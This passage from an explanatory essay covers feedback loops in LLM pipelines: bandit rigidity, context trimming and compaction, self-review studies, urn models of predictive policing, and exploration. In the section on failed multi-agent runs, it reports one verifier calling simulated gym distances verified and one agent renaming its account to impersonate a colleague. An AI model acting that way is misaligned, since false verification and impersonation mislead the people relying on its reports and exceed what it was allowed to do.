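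The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and a free ChatGPT site. The researchers extracted concepts from users' messages and arranged them in a tree. Their main measure of diversity is based on how far apart random pairs of concepts are in the tree, and it includes only concepts related to morality, politics or religion. On this measure, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users, so the simplest prediction got mixed support.

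They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model. In all three cases with enough data, the trend in the main measure turned downwards. Gradual changes in who uses the site or what they ask shouldn't produce a sudden bend. But a new version also has different abilities and a different style, so people may bring different tasks to it straight away. The GPT-4 data also has a four-month gap.

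A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for factors such as language and time. All six versions pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them. What people ask a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and suggest randomised experiments. At most, the chat data show that users' questions narrowed somewhat around updates, which is far from showing that people are stuck in a false belief.

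### When narrowing is right

The closed conversations and the debates had no correct outcome, so they can't show whether narrowing did any harm. Narrowing would probably be harmful in a pipeline meant to suggest new research directions, but conversations with no purpose don't need to cover many topics. Experimenters can measure the harm in bandit tasks because they know which option is best.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, in search of gold. Each run had 100 trips, and before each trip the model read a list of its earlier choices and their results. They did 200 runs for each combination of model, payoffs and sampling settings.

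At first, both planets gave a reward on 25% of trips. The models almost always tried X first, but the runs then diverged. At temperature zero, Gemini chose X on 61% of trips on average, with a standard deviation between runs of 44 percentage points. The deviation was 18 points for people, and would have been about 5 if each trip had been a coin toss. In 90% to 97% of runs at temperature zero, depending on the model, at least four fifths of the trips went to one planet. A model's choices at that setting are nearly fixed by its context, so the differences between runs must have come from luck on the early trips. The runs varied widely from one another despite having little variety within them, as in the urns where one colour takes over.

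This rigidity did not reduce how often the models found gold, because the two planets were equally good. All three models found gold on about 25 trips in 100, the same rate as a player who kept switching. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this is first-degree path dependence.

Wang and colleagues explain the behaviour with a standard learning model, in which a player slowly updates each planet's estimated value and nearly always picks the planet with the higher value. The fit is doubtful. In the model, the chance of choosing the higher-valued planet is $1/(1+e^{-\tau\Delta V})$, where $\Delta V$ is the difference in estimated value, and the researchers limited $\tau$ to at most 5. With payoffs of 25%, $\Delta V$ would typically be no more than about 0.25, which gives a 78% chance of staying. But after an unsuccessful trip at temperature zero, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed about 97% of the time.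 They may also have been repeating earlier choices because those choices were in the context, regardless of whether they had been rewarded. Wang and colleagues suggest adding this tendency to the model in future work.

In the second condition, X yielded gold on 75% of trips and Y on 25%, so narrowing to X was mostly correct. At temperature zero, the models chose X on 95% to 98% of trips, and Gemini found gold on 74 trips out of 100, one fewer than the 75 expected from always choosing X. Raising the temperature to 2 made Gemini's choices more varied and its results considerably worse. It chose X only 65% of the time and found gold on 50 trips out of 100.

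However, the better planet was also the one the models tended to try first, which gave them an advantage in this condition. A fairer test would make Y the better planet in half the runs. Even with this advantage, some runs probably got stuck. The variation between DeepSeek's runs is about what would result if one run in 20 stayed on Y throughout and the others never left X. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found a similar trade-off in models trained on bandit tasks. Training reduced their average losses, but they permanently abandoned the best option more often.

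Rerunning fixes rare errors caused by bad luck. If one run in 20 picks the wrong planet, a majority of three independent runs would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Rerunning would not have helped OLMo with its misleading labels, where all the runs agreed and were wrong.

In the shop example, too, the effective number of diagnoses is 1 whether all ten runs wrongly blame the database or all ten find the memory leak. To tell the two cases apart, the operator could start some runs with the server's memory graph and others with the query log. If the diagnosis then depends on which one came first, the earlier agreement was not evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

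## Which changes let a pipeline correct itself

If the shop's agent always opens the query log first, running it ten more times will only repeat the diagnosis that the database is at fault. To get a different diagnosis, the operator has to change the loop: how much past output the agent reads, how much independent evidence it receives, what it records, how long it keeps using each record, or how often it tries something else.

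### Reading less of the past

Showing a model only its latest turns or discarding lessons after one use reduces the influence of past output. A fresh start removes past output from the context. Anthropic's *best practices* for its coding agent, Claude Code, recommend starting fresh after two failed corrections of the same mistake, because by then the context is full of failed approaches. The user clears the conversation and writes a better first prompt using what they have learned. Anthropic says this almost always works better than a long session of corrections. It gives no figures, but the experiments with repeated wrong answers in the context make the claim plausible.

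OpenAI's *Best practices* for its coding agent, Codex, advises users to stay in one conversation while they work on one problem, because this preserves the reasoning so far. Both companies can be right, since a conversation in which the agent has ruled out four causes is worth keeping, but one in which it has tried the same wrong fix three times probably isn't. Restarting loses whatever the agent got right in the old conversation, unless the user writes it down. A user who writes down the wrong diagnosis carries the error into the new conversation.

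A restart also leaves everything outside the context unchanged. IBM's *Context poisoning*, a help page for the company's coding agent, recommends starting a new task when bad text in the history could cause the same failure again, and notes that rules and project files stay on disk. The shop's agent already starts each ticket with an empty conversation, but its error is in its memory, so restarting would not remove it.

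Some products trim the context automatically. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that deletes old tool results, such as file contents, once the context passes a set length, by default 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent results and, unless a developer changes the setting, all the model's own tool calls. This saves a lot of space because logs are much longer than the conclusions drawn from them. But it removes outside evidence while keeping what the model wrote about it, so if the shop's agent misread a log, the misreading would stay in the context after the log was gone. A placeholder shows the model where a result was deleted, so it can fetch the log again, and developers can exempt chosen tools from clearing.

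Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary that the model writes. By default, Anthropic instructs the model to include the decisions made, the reasons for them and the approaches that failed, so a wrong diagnosis could easily survive as a decision. A person can read and correct that summary, but OpenAI's version produces an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable", so an operator can't inspect it for errors. Compaction can also lose correct details. Anthropic lists tasks that need precise recall of early details as a poor use for it, and *Context Window Management* (2026), a guide to Codex, quotes OpenAI's warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

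### A second look without new evidence

A pipeline can also ask the model to review its own answer, which takes one or two extra calls and no tools. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that two rounds of review lowered accuracy for all four models tested, on every task. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school maths problems, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions. The wrong options on the common-sense questions often look plausible, so a request for review may push the model towards a different option. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing, which kept the model from changing any answer that was already right.

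Results for newer models depend on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* On problems that asked for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, review removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. Such problems are hard to solve but easy to check, because during review the model can go back to the formula and check its answer against each clause.

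On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Haiku's score rose only from 11% to 13.5%. The model also switched to a wrong answer on more than three quarters of the questions it had first answered correctly. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with making several attempts using the same amount of computation, so the extra computation may account for some of the gains.

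Review becomes riskier as the first answers get better, for a reason that Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, puts in a formula. Let $A$ be the accuracy before review, $R$ the share of wrong answers that review repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,R - A\,H$$

When Llama 3.1 70B reviewed its answers to yes/no questions about a passage, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and changed 5.4% of the right ones to wrong. But 89% of its answers were already right, so accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that started at 60% accuracy would have gained about 11 points. Across 29 open models, review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on these reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

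If $R$ and $H$ stayed the same from round to round, repeated review would move accuracy towards $R/(R+H)$, whether it started above or below that value. For Llama's rates the value is 87%, so if 95% of the notes in a memory were right, repeated review at those rates would make the memory less accurate.

A program can choose which answers to review. For Qwen2.5-7B, reviewing every answer on reading questions cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective review raised it to 86.0%. On causal reasoning, however, Qwen3-Coder stayed at 56.1% with selective review, although reviewing every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats the selective-review results as exploratory.

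Models may also miss errors because the errors are their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors come from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for this blind spot across 14 open models, and says that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. Labelling stored text as another agent's work might therefore help a model find mistakes in it, with almost no extra work. But a more critical model could also change more right answers to wrong ones, and a label can't help with errors that the model wouldn't recognise in anyone's work.

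Labels are probably more useful for recording where a claim came from. Suppose the shop's second lesson included a note that the agent took the diagnosis from the first lesson and never opened the server's memory graph. A later agent could then count the two lessons as one piece of evidence.

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) added a single outside check to repeated review. Three small models produced 144 sequences of ten revisions each. In half of the sequences, the third revision included a check such as a calculation or a looked-up fact. Without the check, the models changed less and less of their text, and the average difference between versions fell from 0.193 to 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. With the check, the difference rose 28%, from 0.148 just before it to 0.190 just after.

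That increase reflects changed wording, which is expected when a model has just received new information, so it doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. Serval's ledger experiment is better evidence for outside checks, but its reminders came before every message, so it doesn't show that a single check is enough.

### Evidence that agents ignored

Sometimes a pipeline already has the evidence it needs to correct itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. A Claude model read each run in full and recorded where the error entered, what contradicted it and how the agents responded. In the larger of the study's two collections, which supplied 88 of the runs, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. Of all the original errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information and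 26% were invented facts or results.

In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. Agents acted on it in seven of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input, but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

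In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but none of the responses fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind the old one, so the same problem came back in another form.

The Claude model also judged which controls could have detected and reached each error:

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
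| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits from the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops runs that are stuck | 40% |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% |

Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it did to other systems. In a run from another collection, an agent that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner renamed its own account "Alex Turner", and restoring the agent would not change the name back. The agent also sent the question to the wrong person and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

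The sample contains only failures, not runs in which agents used the evidence and recovered, so it can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. The only human annotations Wang and colleagues had for checking the model's records were existing labels of each run's decisive mistake, and they did not rerun any agents with the controls in place. Still, the results suggest that supplying more evidence won't be enough if only the same agent reads it, with the same belief in its context.

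Anthropic's guide recommends a reviewer that starts with a fresh context and sees the finished change and the criteria for it, but not the reasoning that produced it. This requires another run, and a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. If the reviewer uses the same model as the agent, it may also miss the same problems. Another option is a program that runs tests and blocks the agent from finishing until they pass. The agent's reasoning is less likely to affect the result, but the program can find only problems that the tests cover.

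### Correcting for where an agent looks

An agent can also mislead itself by recording accurate evidence from only the places it chooses to look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn in which each ball is a recorded crime, coloured by region. One police officer covers two regions, A and B, and each day visits one of them with probability equal to its share of the records. The officer finds a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ when visiting A and $\lambda_B$ when visiting B, and adds a record for each crime found.

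If $x$ is A's share of the records, the officer visits A and finds a crime there with probability $x\lambda_A$, and does the same in B with probability $(1-x)\lambda_B$. The next record therefore comes from A with probability

$$f(x) = \frac{x\,\lambda_A}{x\,\lambda_A + (1-x)\,\lambda_B}$$

If the two crime rates are equal, this is Pólya's urn, and the regions end up with random shares of the patrols. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the only equilibrium shares are 0 and 1, and B eventually gets every patrol, although it should get about 52% in proportion to crime.

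B wins from any start that includes a record from B, so this runaway isn't lock-in. But for rates this close, the drift is extremely weak. Starting from ten records each, B would reach 90% only after about 350 billion records on the average path. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter far more than the difference in crime. The drift was stronger in simulations with estimated drug use in Oakland, California. When the region with the most recorded incidents was paired with the second-highest, it should have received 57% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

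Residents' reports reduce the bias because they don't depend on where the officer goes, but they don't remove it. In another pair of Oakland regions, the busier one should have received 61% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 66% when residents' reports and officers' finds have equal weight.

Their correction changes what the officer records. After each find, draw a second ball from the urn, and add the record only if the ball is the other region's colour. A find in A then has a $1-x$ chance of entering the records, and a find in B has an $x$ chance. The probabilities of adding a record on a given day become

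$$\text{from A: } x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x), \qquad \text{from B: } (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$$

Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, which cancels in their ratio. The next record therefore comes from A with probability $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$, whatever the current share is. The urn function is now flat, with a single equilibrium at the true ratio. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 days in which the officer spends 90% of the time in A.

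| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Days visited | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found, at rates of 10% and 11% | 90 | 11 |
| Chance of recording each find | 10% | 90% |
| Records added | 9 | 9.9 |

The corrected records show the true ratio of 10 to 11, whereas the uncorrected ones would suggest that A had eight times as much crime as B. Ensign and colleagues also put this filter in front of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program itself. In simulations, its predictions then fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio.

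The officer throws away about four fifths of the finds this way. The officer could instead keep every find and divide it by the probability of the visit, a standard method in surveys. The 90 finds in A would then count as 90/0.9 = 100, and the 11 in B as 11/0.1 = 110. But if the officer visited B on only 1% of days, each find there would count 100 times, so one lucky find could change the result a lot. Neither method can estimate crime in a region the officer never visits. Both also assume that visits find crime at the true rate. If officers recorded minor offences in A and ignored them in B, the corrected records would settle on the wrong ratio.

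In an agent's memory, the regions correspond to the checks it can run. If the shop's agent opens the query log on nine tickets out of ten and the memory graph on one, its notes will mostly describe slow queries. To apply the correction, the agent would store each finding with the probability of running the check that produced it, and weight the finding accordingly. Agents don't usually know these probabilities, but the operator could estimate them from replicate runs or have a program choose the first check at random with known odds. It may be simpler to record every check, including those that found nothing, and compare how often each kind of check finds a problem. A diagnosis copied from an earlier lesson would not count as a finding.

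This corrects for how often the agent checks the database, but the agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from what it finds. The shop's query log nearly always contains a slow query, so even a corrected memory would record that the database looked busy at almost every check. The agent would also need to know how often slow queries appear when checkout is working normally.

### Letting old records fade

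Forgetting changes how long a record counts. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, writes Pólya's urn as a running average, which makes the difference easy to see. If $p_i$ is the chance of drawing red at draw $i$, and $X_i$ is 1 if that draw is red and 0 otherwise, then

$$p_i = \frac{i}{i+1}\,p_{i-1} + \frac{1}{i+1}\,X_{i-1}$$

When a new draw has weight $1/(i+1)$, each draw counts for less than the one before it. Forgetting replaces this weight with a constant $a$, so new evidence has the same influence however long the pipeline has been running.

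Letting a pipeline correct itself this way also adds noise. Suppose every new note comes from a fresh check that is right 80% of the time, and the memory starts out mostly wrong. The table shows how quickly the share of correct notes recovers and how far it typically strays from 80% afterwards.

| Weight of the newest note | Tasks needed to close half the gap to 80% | Typical random deviation |
|---|---|---|
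| Equal weights, starting with 1,000 notes | 1,000 | about 1 point |
| 2% | 34 | 4 points |
| 10% | 7 | 9 points |

Copying slows recovery here too. If the urn function has a slope of 0.9, a memory that gives each new note a weight of 2% needs about 350 tasks to close half the gap, compared with 34 without copying.

Forgetting works only if correct evidence keeps arriving. If an agent just copies its notes, giving new notes a constant weight drives the memory to a single diagnosis, as in the urn whose batches grew in proportion to its contents. Ensign and colleagues' simulations of the policing urn still showed runaway feedback when each record had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, because removing old records from both regions does not send the officer to the neglected one.

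Expiry also removes correct lessons that are rarely needed. If the shop's payment processor has an outage twice a year, a lesson that expires after 28 days will be gone before the next outage. An operator could exempt lessons about rare faults, but wrong ones would then last just as long.

### Trying something else

An agent that always prefers the option with the best record may never learn that another is better. Exploration means sometimes trying the others. Suppose the shop's agent picked its first check at random on 10% of tickets, with equal chances for the query log and the memory graph. It would open the graph first on at least 5% of tickets, so the chance of never doing so in 60 tickets would be at most 5%. To correct for how often it makes each check first, it would count a finding from either one at most 20 times.

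A more selective method adds a bonus for options with few trials, as one memory design did when choosing how to use its records. In a standard version, an agent that has made $t$ choices so far, $n$ of them for a particular option, scores that option as

$$\text{average result} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

and picks the highest score. With $c = 0.5$, a query log that helped on 80% of 50 tickets scores 0.94. A memory graph that helped on one of two tickets scores 1.20, so the agent opens the graph next. If the graph keeps failing to help, its average and its bonus both fall, and the agent goes back to the log.

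Exploration means the agent tries a worse option on some tickets, so it is a bad idea where one wrong trial could do lasting damage, such as deleting customers' orders. The results also have to distinguish between the options. In the shop, restarting the database seemed to work because the procedure also restarted the shop's program. Restarting only the database would test the diagnosis, since a program stalled by the leak would stay stalled. Customers would wait longer on that ticket, but the agent would have its first evidence against the diagnosis.

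A pipeline can try alternatives in parallel runs, so no single run has to change course. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of using nine responses per school maths problem from a version of GPT-3.5. Three copies of the model that answered and then debated for two rounds got 83.0% right, while a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%. A single answer got 76.7%. Nine answers cost about nine times as much as one, so voting makes most sense for important decisions.

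Voting can't correct an error that most of the runs share, so the runs need to differ in something that could expose it, such as the first check, the model or the source of the data. If every run gets the server's memory use from the same broken monitor, changing the model or the order of the checks won't reveal the leak until someone measures memory use another way.
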